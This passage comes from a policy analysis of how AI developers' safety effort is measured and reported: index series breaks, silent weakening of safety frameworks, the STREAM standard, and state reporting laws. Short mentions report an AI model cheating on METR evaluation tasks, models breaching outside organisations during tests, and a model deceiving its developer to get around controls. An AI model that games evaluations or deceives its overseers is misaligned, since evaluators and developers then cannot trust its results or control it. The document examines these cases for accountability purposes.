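Suppose developer A reports 30 days of external testing one year and 40 the next. The figure may have risen because A changed its definition, for example to include days when testers had only an unfinished version. It may also have risen because it now covers a company that A has just bought, or because A switched from time sheets to login records, which pick up days that testers forget to enter. If somebody has to judge which days count as serious testing, a new judge may be more generous than the old one. If A's report converts the days into a rating such as "adequate", the rating also depends on how much testing the rater expects.

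A series break is a change in definition, method or coverage that prevents direct comparison of the figures before and after it. New raters and new expectations cause the same problem but are harder to notice, because the indicator's name and unit stay the same.

### Fixed and rising standards

Suppose outside testers spend 1,000 hours on each of A's yearly models. A scores 100% every year if the requirement stays at 1,000 hours. But a regulator might require 1,000 hours for a model that can explain a cyberattack, 1,500 for one that can write the code, and 2,250 for one that can carry out the attack alone. If A's models pass through these stages in three years, its score falls from 100% to 67% and then 44%, even though the testing hours stay the same.

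The score is effort divided by the requirement, so it can fall even when effort rises. If A's effort grows by 20% while the requirement grows by 50%, the new score is 1.2/1.5, or 80% of the old one. A is doing more on safety than last year but is further from doing enough. A report has to give the hours and the requirement separately so that readers can see both changes.

Expert grades can mix the two standards. The Future of Life Institute asks its reviewers to grade against an absolute scale, but a reviewer may still expect more of a company whose models have become more dangerous. The institute also added the European Union's code of practice to the grading sheets in Winter 2025, and laws from California, New York and Illinois in Summer 2026. It describes these additions as context, not a rubric, but a reviewer who has just read what the law requires may be less impressed by a voluntary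 policy.

### Three editions of the AI Safety Index

The next table combines the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the Summer 2026 edition. It leaves out Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which were not in the Summer 2025 edition. That edition listed Z.ai under its old name, Zhipu AI.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
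|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Companies | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
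| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |

The number of indicators is slightly uncertain, because the web page for Summer 2025 lists 33 and the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary of that edition gives 34.

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 points, crossing the boundary at 2.3. If each score has a standard error of 0.2, as in the rough estimate used for the rankings, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.28, nearly ten times OpenAI's drop. Anthropic's rise of 0.02 since Summer 2025 is even smaller. Neither change is evidence that the company did more or less. OpenAI's rise of 0.18 over the same year is slightly better evidence of improvement, but is also well within the margin of error.

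The institute says that keeping the indicators largely stable lets readers follow each company over time. About 31 indicators appear in all three editions, but the institute has regrouped some of them. In Summer 2025, lobbying on safety regulation was one of five governance indicators. From Winter 2025, a broader version of it was one of ten information-sharing indicators. If a reviewer weights the indicators in a domain equally, this change halved the indicator's share of the overall score, from 3.3% to 1.7%.

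Only four reviewers served on all three panels. If the newcomers were stricter than the people they replaced, every company's score would fall a little. A reader can look for this by comparing a company's change with the average change, much as Propper and colleagues subtracted Scotland's waiting times from England's. The eight companies in both of the last two editions lost 0.16 points on average. OpenAI lost only 0.03, so it improved relative to the others even though its letter grade fell.

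This comparison can't show whether the panel became stricter or the companies became worse. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development, which is some reason to think the companies became worse. The institute could test whether the panel became stricter by mixing a few of the Winter 2025 grading sheets in with the new ones, without the dates. If reviewers now gave a C to evidence that earned a C+ in 2025, their standard would have risen.

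The information available to reviewers also changed. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time in Winter 2025, but they can't all have been new to it, since the institute had praised OpenAI's answers in the summer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new, and the institute listed their answers among the year's improvements. Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.32 points that winter, and part of the rise may have come from reviewers learning about practices that already existed.

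Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, Meta started answering the survey and xAI stopped. Axios reported that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The ranks make the change look larger than it was, because only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in Winter 2025. Still, xAI lost 0.52 points, which is more than it could have lost through the one indicator that rewards answering the survey. It is less clear whether Meta's gain of 0.22 points reflects anything beyond its decision to answer.

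DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 points and then fell by 0.55. The rise coincided with the institute adding a section explaining Chinese regulation to its grading sheets, to reduce bias against Chinese companies. The section stayed in the next edition, so it can't explain the fall.

An average over all companies also depends on which companies are included. The average score fell from 1.56 in Winter 2025 to 1.27 in Summer 2026. Without Mistral, which joined the Index in last place, the Summer 2026 average would have been 1.39. Adding Mistral therefore accounts for about two fifths of the fall.

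### New openness or a new questionnaire?

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies' disclosure out of 100, the average rose sharply and then fell almost as sharply.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised set |
| Source of information | Researchers' search of public sources | Companies' own reports | Seven companies' own reports, six compiled by researchers |

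The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed both to show whether companies become more or less transparent over time and to adjust its indicators as the field changed, which are hard to do together.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept every indicator from the first edition and the requirement for earning each point. But instead of searching the internet for the information, the researchers asked companies to report it. The average score rose by 21 points in about six months. Companies could have become more open, or the researchers could have missed information in 2023 that the companies later pointed out.

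The evidence mostly suggests that scores rose because companies became more open. Their reports contained information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public before. If each of these earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, which is 4 points above the 2023 average. The eight companies that took part both times gained 19 points on average, so new companies don't explain the rise.

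Three of those eight were assessed on the same model in both years. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, while OpenAI gained one point for GPT-4. If the new method had automatically raised everyone's score, OpenAI should have gained more.

The questionnaire probably caused much of this openness, though. Some companies also disclosed more without changing what they did. Several, for example, disclosed for the first time that they used no human labour to create training data. Some of the openness did not last. AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but had stopped by 2025. The 2024 rise therefore shows that companies will disclose more when researchers ask them directly, but it is weaker evidence that they had become more open by habit.

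The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because, for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) revised the indicators, added companies and compiled six of the thirteen reports themselves. Two of the new companies, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14 each. Without them, the average would have been 45.5.

Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, which suggests that scores partly measure how much work a company puts into answering. Mistral prepared its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and lost 37 points. But Anthropic did the same and lost only 5, and Meta lost 29 despite preparing its own report both times. The way researchers collected the information can't explain Meta's fall, so either Meta disclosed less or the revised indicators were harder for it to meet.

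Wan and colleagues describe the 2025 average of 40.7 as a return to the 2023 level of 37, but the two scores are based on different sets of questions. Their comparisons are more reliable when they identify particular facts that a company used to disclose and no longer does, such as AI21's energy use.

An index can still change its indicators. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the United Nations' Human Development Index changed several times in the 1990s and 2000s and is still among the most trusted measures of its kind. Questions about AI models become outdated faster than questions about schooling and life expectancy. But scores from before and after a revision can't be compared unless somebody scores the same companies on both versions.

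### Promises that change under the same name

A developer can also change the promises it measures itself against. Suppose developer A's safety framework contains 20 commitments and A keeps 15 of them. The next year A deletes the five it broke and reports that it has kept all 15. Its compliance rate rises from 75% to 100% even though its conduct hasn't changed.

To find changes like this, Zhu collected 43 framework versions from twelve developers and traced each commitment through twelve pairs of successive versions. Zhu classified each commitment in the older version as unchanged, strengthened, weakened, removed, or moved to another document, and counted anything in the newer version without a predecessor as an addition. Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

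Companies had published an account for eight of the twelve pairs, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts identified 140 of the changes clearly, mentioned 134 only in general terms, and left out 118. The silent revision rate is therefore 64% on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated them. This includes commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which Zhu counted as weaker. Without them, the share is 70%.

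The 75% figure covers only changes to existing commitments. It leaves out 173 new ones, including 57 from Meta's 2026 revision. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakening makes up only about 48% of all material changes. The evidence therefore supports the claim that companies usually weakened existing commitments when they changed them. It doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall, because that depends on whether the new commitments are worth more than the lost ones.

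The companies' accounts also failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version mentioned only "historical rates", but the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. A reader who relied on the announcement would probably have assumed that the threshold had become more precise.

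Two people can read documents with the same version number and still see different text. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced with altered text under the same label or web address, and two of the replacements materially changed a commitment. Anyone who tracks a company's promises should therefore save a copy of each document.

The simplest remedy is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Zhu traced only one redlined revision in full, and its redline showed all five material changes. Two of these were not clear from Anthropic's written accounts alone.

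### When the instrument is faulty

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model completes it with a 50% success rate. The time horizon measures capability, not safety effort, but a standard that rises with capability needs a measure like this.

In March 2026 METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, and a correction that month cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Suppose METR had estimated a time horizon of 10 hours for one model before the correction and 9 hours for its successor afterwards. The successor would look weaker, but if the full 20% applied to the first model, its corrected value would be 8 hours and the successor would be stronger. An index maker that finds a fault like this has to recalculate the old figures as well as fix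 the new ones.

A harder problem is that a result can depend on how the evaluator scores cheating. In METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The time horizon is lower if those attempts count as failures and higher if they count as successes. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

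The choice of scoring rule would largely determine any measure that divided testing effort by capability. If outsiders had tested such a model for 1,130 hours, they would have spent 100 hours per hour of time horizon using the lowest estimate of that horizon, 16 using the middle one and about 4 using the highest. If a developer's models cheated more each year, testing could appear to keep up with capability or fall behind, depending on a rule that few readers would notice. The developer should apply one rule to every year and publish the results under the others.

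### Linking an old series to a new one

If a developer has to change a definition, it can measure one period both ways and use the overlap to connect the two series. Suppose A used to count every hour for which outside testers had access to its model, including time they spent waiting for passwords. It now counts only the hours they worked. In the year of the change, the old count is 70 hours and the new one is 50. The next year A has only the new count, 55. The linked figure for that year is

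$$L_t = N_t \times \frac{O_b}{N_b} = 55 \times \frac{70}{50} = 77$$

Here $N_t$ is the new count in year $t$, and $O_b$ and $N_b$ are the old and new counts in the overlap year. A's testing rose by 10% on either scale, and A can compare 77 with its figures from before the change.

The calculation assumes that testers still spend two sevenths of their time waiting. If they instead wait 20 hours a year no matter how much they work, the right answer is 55 + 20, or 75. One year of overlap can't show which assumption is better, but two years often can.

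The ratio depends on the company as well as the definition. If developer B's testers never have to wait, its old and new counts are identical, and applying A's ratio would adjust B's count for waiting time that didn't exist. An index maker should therefore use each company's own ratio to link its old and new figures. Scores with an upper limit need extra care because a ratio of 70 to 50 would turn a new score of 75 out of 100 into 105.

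A company could also manipulate the overlap year. If A reported 45 hours under the new definition instead of 50, the ratio would rise and the next year's 55 would become 86. That one false figure would inflate every later one, so somebody outside the company should check the overlap year especially carefully. Errors also accumulate with each link, so it is better to measure the old version again occasionally than to rely on a long chain.

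Multiplying by a ratio makes sense for hours, which have a true zero, but not for letter grades, which give only an order. Suppose a company gets a C under an old grading scheme and a D under a new one in the same year, and then improves to a C under the new scheme. On the usual American scale, where an F is 0 and an A is 4, the linked grade is 2 × 2/1 = 4, an A. If an F is 1 and an A is 5, it is 3 × 3/2 = 4.5, halfway between a B and an A. If the new scheme is instead assumed to be one letter stricter, the linked grade is a B, and there is no way to tell from the grades alone which result is right.

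For grades, a report can give at most the direction of change on indicators that stayed the same. Five of the six domains in the AI Safety Index kept the same list of indicators between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, and the sixth, current harms, gained two indicators.

| Domain with unchanged indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B to C+ (down) | B to C+ (down) |
| Safety frameworks | C+ to B− (up) | C+ to C+ (same) |
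| Existential safety | D to D+ (up) | D to D+ (up) |
| Governance | B− to B (up) | C+ to C (down) |
| Information sharing | A− to B+ (down) | B to B− (down) |

Anthropic's overall score changed by 0.01 points between these editions, but its grades rose in three of the five domains and fell in two. Comparing only overall scores can miss domain changes that offset each other.

Even a domain grade can rise while one of its indicators gets worse. In Summer 2025 the institute credited Anthropic with the only human trials of whether a model helps people with tasks relevant to biological weapons. In Winter 2025 it noted that Anthropic had run no such trial in its latest round of testing, yet the company's grade for risk assessment rose from C+ to B. The reviewers may have rated other parts of its testing more highly, or the panel's new members may have been more generous.

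Single indicators support clearer statements. In Summer 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Index that had published its whistleblowing policy. By the time of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic had published one too. No company had run a trial with human participants on the flagship model that the institute assessed in 2026. Compared with a year earlier, Anthropic was doing more on the first indicator and less on the second, so whether it did more on safety overall depends on how much each indicator matters.

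## Writing a standard safety report

Comparisons between developers, or between one developer's figures in different years, often fail because a definition, a method or a margin of error is missing. In a standard report, every developer gives these details in the same form, which also makes omissions obvious. Several standards and laws already cover safety reporting by AI developers, but most call for descriptions, which people can read side by side but can't easily rank.

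### STREAM's 28 criteria

The most detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers a small part of safety work. It sets out what developers should disclose about benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version leaves out experiments with human participants and attempts by experts to break a model's safeguards, which require different disclosures.

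| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which score would rule out a dangerous ability |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How many questions the test has |
| Elicitation (getting the model to do its best) | 3 | Which safeguards were active |
| Model performance | 3 | The margin of error and the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | How well human experts did |
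| Interpretation | 5 | How long the safety team had to consider the results before release |

Few tests have to meet all 28 criteria, because some of the criteria are alternatives. For example, three apply only if people grade the answers, and three others apply only if a model does.

Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report gets 0 points if it misses the minimum, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and 1 point if it also provides all or most of the rest. For example, if a developer reports only that its model scored 47.3%, the report gets 0 points on the uncertainty criterion. It gets half a point if it adds a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, and 1 point if it also states that the result comes from 10 runs.

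These points measure only how well a developer describes its tests. A report can get full marks for a badly designed test if it gives outsiders enough detail to see that the design is bad. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. All the information has to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in someone else's paper. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement about it instead.

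The points are a poor basis for ranking developers. A report that fully meets 10 criteria and one that partly meets 20 would both get 10 points, although readers may learn much more from one than from the other. The scoring also covers only the tests that a report includes. Suppose a developer describes one test well enough for 18 points out of 20 and another for only 6. The developer's average is 12, and leaving out the second test would raise it to 18 but give readers less information. McCaslin and colleagues show the grades for each test in a chart, which is harder to game than an average but still doesn't show whether a test was left out.

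### Three system cards from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write the standard. Two of them usually scored each test independently, and then all three discussed the scores. They sent their conclusions to the companies for comment.

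They count 23 criteria, apparently treating the alternatives as one. At least one of the system cards met 16 of these fully or in part, and eight fully. Reporting on individual tests was much worse. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any single test was 11 of 23 in the Claude card and 5 of 19 in the Gemini card.

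The companies could improve their reports just by copying one another. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to solve problems in laboratory work. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its result but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. Google DeepMind had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts.

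OpenAI's use of the same test shows how much a small change in method can matter. The company used an easy format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older model o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a format in which the model has to find all the correct answers. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Someone who had only the first pair of scores would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not that the format might hide a difference between the models. It couldn't have followed the recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 card came out.

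None of the three cards met the other seven criteria. They included no sample questions, for instance, even though Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions that readers had no other way to judge. They also didn't state which combination of results would have changed the company's conclusion about the danger. Without that, readers can't tell whether a company would have called its model acceptable regardless of its scores.

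Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores, and three cards from one season are weak evidence about the industry today. But the companies wrote all three before STREAM existed, so they weren't writing to score well on it. Anyone scoring a newer card has to consider that the developer may have written it with the checklist in mind.

Newer formats aim to cover other kinds of tests. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary for tests of general-purpose models, to make results easier to reproduce and understand and to make it easier to hold someone responsible for them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines a developer's report with data from the test runs and a description of the benchmark, and adapts the display to the reader. Like STREAM, these formats cover tests of models, so they wouldn't help readers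 compare how much developers put into safety.

### What laws and voluntary schemes ask for

Two American states have passed laws requiring safety reports from developers of the most powerful models. Digital Policy Alert lists California's law, SB 53, as in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). In the European Union, developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI law, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

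The other two schemes in the table are voluntary. The Hiroshima framework is a questionnaire about a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run the questionnaire since February 2025. Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in the February 2026 version of its safety framework.

| Scheme | Who reports | What | To whom | How often | Figures required? |
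|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Signatories whose models could pose large-scale risks | Safety framework, a report on each model, serious incidents | EU AI Office, with public summaries where needed | Before release, then updates | Mostly descriptions, but risk levels must be measurable |
| SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with more duties for big companies | Framework, report on each model, risks from internal use, incidents | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Framework yearly, model report at release, internal use usually every three months | No figures for safety effort |
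| RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | The public and an office in the state's financial regulator | As in California, with incidents reported within 72 hours | No figures for safety effort |
| Hiroshima framework | Any developer that volunteers | Answers about risks, security, governance and research | The OECD, which publishes them | Yearly updates encouraged | No, descriptions are enough |
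| Risk Reports | Anthropic | Its case for how much risk its models pose | The public, with some details removed | Every three to six months | No fixed set of figures |

The New York law leaves developers considerable freedom in how they report. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" in its legislative findings, but it lets a large developer publish "summaries" of its risk assessments and their results in any form, including inside a system card. The developer must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. One company could meet that requirement with a table of testers' hours and another with a sentence saying that outsiders had advised it. The new office can make rules, so it may later specify a format.

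A large developer also has to publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, along with a justification. This should make it harder to change a framework without announcing it. But the law doesn't require a list of changes, so a developer could give its main reason for a revision without mentioning most of the weakened promises that Zhu's silent revision rate would count.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers the theft of a model, or loss of control over one, if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people or causing over a billion dollars in damage. The only kind of incident that doesn't require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows an increased risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's three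 breaches of other organisations during tests probably wouldn't qualify unless the models had deceived Anthropic in this way. Most developers will therefore report no incidents in most years, so readers can't use the counts to tell which of them has the safest models or the best monitoring.

Both states also want to know about risks from models that a company uses internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes SB 53's requirement that companies send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. A report that comes only with a public release would miss the period of internal use before it. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* notes that Anthropic had its model Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The guide offers a single format for internal-use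 reports, meant to satisfy California, New York and the EU Code together. If developers adopted it, officials could at least compare answers to the same questions.

The Hiroshima questionnaire comes closest to covering safety effort, because it has a section on research and investment in safety. But a developer can answer by describing a few projects, so companies spending $5 million and $500 million could give much the same answer. Risk Reports are better suited to following one company over time, but if Anthropic called a risk "low" in two successive reports, readers would have to check whether it meant the same thing both times.

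Descriptions do support some comparisons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked the frameworks of twelve developers for nine elements. All twelve described some form of accountability, nine gave conditions for stopping a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. A developer with a halting condition has promised something that a developer without one hasn't. But two developers can both be counted as having a condition even if one has named a test score and the other has promised to use its judgment. The EU Code, as quoted by METR, reduces this problem for risk levels by requiring each signatory to define measurable levels, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. Each company still chooses its own levels, so reaching the second level may mean different things at different companies.

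### More information for fewer readers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing safety information by who needs it. Governments would receive everything, including how a company trains its models and what it plans to train next. Other developers and selected outside experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards. If a developer found that its model could write a new kind of malicious software, for example, other developers would learn about the ability and the safeguards but not the model's design.

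A developer would receive other companies' information only if it contributed its own, which gives companies a reason to join. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers could pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as they report in good faith. Kolt and colleagues would remove companies' names from some reports before sharing them with rivals, though they admit that a reader could sometimes guess the company from the tests it used.

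Kolt and colleagues point out that a duty to disclose test results may also deter some developers from testing rigorously, because the results could embarrass them or be used as evidence in a lawsuit. They suggest legal protection for companies that report, and penalties for those that negligently or deliberately report falsely. A standard report could help by requiring developers to list the tests they decided not to run and explain why.

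The kinds of information that the proposal separates can overlap. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a method for making a model follow instructions can be both a safeguard, which rivals would be allowed to see, and part of how the model works, which would be kept from them. Safety compute raises the same difficulty, because the amount describes a company's safety work but also reveals something about the scale of its research.

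### The case for public reports

California's governor vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies have no settled norms of transparency and that outsiders know too little about such things as how the companies test models before release. It argues that more openness would help customers choose, put pressure on companies to compete on safety, and give legislators better evidence for future laws. It calls its approach "trust but verify", so it also recommends outside evaluations, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release. A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to put these recommendations into law with a "very light-touch approach".

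The California experts acknowledge that compulsory reports face a constitutional problem in the United States. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts tend to accept laws that require plain facts, such as ingredient lists, more readily than laws that require a company's views on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech.

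This may favour narrow indicators over broad ones. A legal requirement to report how many hours outside testers spent with a model looks more factual than a requirement to explain why the model is acceptably safe. "Share of compute spent on safety" falls in between, because a company may object to the government's definition of safety. A regulator could reduce this problem by naming the kinds of work to count, such as testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, without requiring the company to agree that they make up "safety".

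### An entry for safety compute

STREAM provides a form with blanks for each detail, and the same approach works for reporting a developer's inputs. The entry below is an invented example for developer A. It gives compute in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour.

| Field | Developer A's entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Share of research compute, over the calendar year, used for jobs whose main purpose is to reduce harm from AI systems |
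| Numerator | 18 million chip-hours |
| Denominator | 300 million chip-hours, covering all training, experiments and tests |
| Result | 6.0%, or 10.0% including research that serves safety and capability equally |
| Excluded | Serving customers, including filters on their messages; 12 million chip-hours of mixed research, which count only towards the higher result |
| Method version | Version 2. Version 1 also counted tests of general ability as safety |
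| Uncertainty | 6.0% plus or minus 0.8 points, from a check of 1,000 chip-hours |
| Change since the last report | Share up from 5.5% to 6.0%, and amount up from 11 million to 18 million chip-hours, both on version 2. The last report gave 8.0% on version 1 |
| Who checked it | An outside accounting firm chose and classified the sample. Nobody outside A checked the denominator |
| What it does not show | Whether the research was useful, whether A's models are safe, or how much work A did that needs little compute |

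The method version prevents the most obvious mistake, which is to compare this year's 6.0% with the 8.0% in the last report and conclude that safety's share fell by a quarter. On the same definition, the share rose by half a percentage point. A could calculate this only because it had kept its old records and reclassified them.

The uncertainty comes from errors in how A labels its jobs. The accounting firm picked 1,000 chip-hours at random and decided for itself whether each went to safety. It disagreed with A on 16. A had labelled eight as safety that the firm would not have counted, and had missed eight that it would have counted. The errors cancel out, so the estimate stays at 6.0%, but another sample could have turned out differently. When the two kinds of error are equally common, the standard error is

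$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{8 + 8}}{1000} = 0.004$$

or 0.4 percentage points. Doubling it gives the usual 95% margin of 0.8.

If last year's share has the same standard error, the difference between the two years has a standard error of $0.4\sqrt{2}$, or nearly 0.6 points, so the rise of 0.5 points could easily be chance. The rise in the amount of compute used for safety is much clearer, at 7 million chip-hours with a standard error of about 1.4 million. A can therefore say that it used more compute for safety than last year, but not that safety got a larger share of its research.

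When comparing A with other companies, how mixed research is counted matters more than labelling errors. A's two results are 4 points apart, five times the margin of error from labelling, so checking the labels more carefully would do little to settle A's "true" share.

A reader can see from the line about who checked the figure that the denominator is its weakest part, and can ask about that first. A could move 60 million chip-hours of training from "research" to "serving customers", perhaps because the trained models will soon go on sale. The denominator would fall to 240 million and the share would rise to 7.5% without any change in the safety research. The accounting firm wouldn't notice, because it looked only at jobs that A had already classed as research.

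### Secrets, small companies and bad habits

A company may object that the entry reveals too much to rivals, who could use the 300 million chip-hours A spent on research to estimate how large its next model could be. Company A could publish only the percentages and give the amounts to a regulator, much as Kolt and colleagues suggest. But readers would then lose the clearest evidence that A had done more than last year.

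A could instead publish the amount as an index, with last year as 100 and this year as 164. This hides the number of chip-hours, but anybody can still calculate that A's total research compute grew by half, because the amount rose by 64% while the share rose from 5.5% to 6.0%. If A wants to keep that growth secret, it can publish the share or the index, but not both. The definition, the exclusions and the method version reveal hardly anything a rival could use, so secrecy is a weak reason for omitting them.

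The New York law allows developers to remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that nobody should remove a finding from an outside assessment merely because it makes the developer look bad. In a standard report, developers could mark every gap where the answer should be, so that readers can still compare reports on everything else.

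Small developers have a better case against long reports, because much of the work doesn't depend on a company's size. If checking one sampled chip-hour takes five minutes, checking 1,000 takes about 83 hours, whether A has 3,000 employees or 20. A small company could check 250 instead, in about 21 hours. With the same rate of disagreement, the standard error would double to 0.8 points, which is reasonable as long as the report gives the margin.

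The state laws also require less of smaller companies. In New York, the full duties apply only to developers that trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including the revenues of companies they belong to or control. A smaller company with a model of that size has to publish only basic facts, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, though it must still report critical incidents. McCaslin and colleagues also tried to limit the work STREAM requires, and found when writing their own sample answers that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

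However, revenue is an imperfect guide to danger. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. A company with 20 employees and a model that can design viruses should probably report its biological tests in full, even if it doesn't have to report how it divides its compute. It would make sense for reporting requirements on tests to depend on what the model can do, and for those on spending to depend on the company's size.

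A template can keep a poor measure in use, and this is the most important objection to it for comparisons over time. Once ten companies have built software to calculate a share of compute, they have a reason to resist a better measure, and index makers don't want to lose their series. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues warn that early policy choices can be hard to undo, and recommend that policymakers be ready to replace a metric as well as adjust its threshold. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard a starting point and expect it to contain some mistakes. But each correction can create a series break, as the revisions to the Foundation Model Transparency Index did.

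A template can avoid much of this conflict by fixing the questions and letting the measures change. Every indicator needs a definition, a margin of error and a list of exclusions, whether it counts chip-hours or testers' days. The people who run the standard could give every measure a review date, when they would have to justify keeping it. When a measure changes, they could require companies to report the old and new versions together for a year.

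Companies will also get better at filling in the form without telling readers much. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking specific questions, such as whether somebody independently reviewed the answer key, instead of asking how the developer made the test. Companies could still copy phrases from their model answers. The last line of A's entry is the most likely to become a stock sentence, because every company can truthfully write that compute doesn't measure the quality of research. It would be more useful to require companies to describe one important piece of safety work from that year that the figure missed. A might then report that four employees spent three months finding out how staff could misuse its models, and used almost no compute.

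*Evaluation Cards* is looser, describing its format as a permissive standard rather than a prescriptive checklist. That makes it easier to include something new but harder to insist that a company supply a missing detail. A report could combine the two approaches by requiring a few fixed entries and leaving space for anything else the company learned. A form limited to test results would have had no place for the unwanted behaviour that OpenAI discovered through internal use.

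## Deciding who sees the figures, who checks them and what depends on them

Once developer A has completed its entry for safety compute, somebody has to decide who sees the figure, who checks it and what A gains or loses by it. If a newspaper prints A's 6.0% in a table, the figure is public and unchecked, and A's reputation depends on it. Alternatively, a regulator could receive the figure in confidence and fine A if it fell, or an auditor could check it and publish only a conclusion. The pressure to distort a figure comes from what depends on it, and secrecy and audits change that pressure only indirectly.

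### Confidential figures and industry totals

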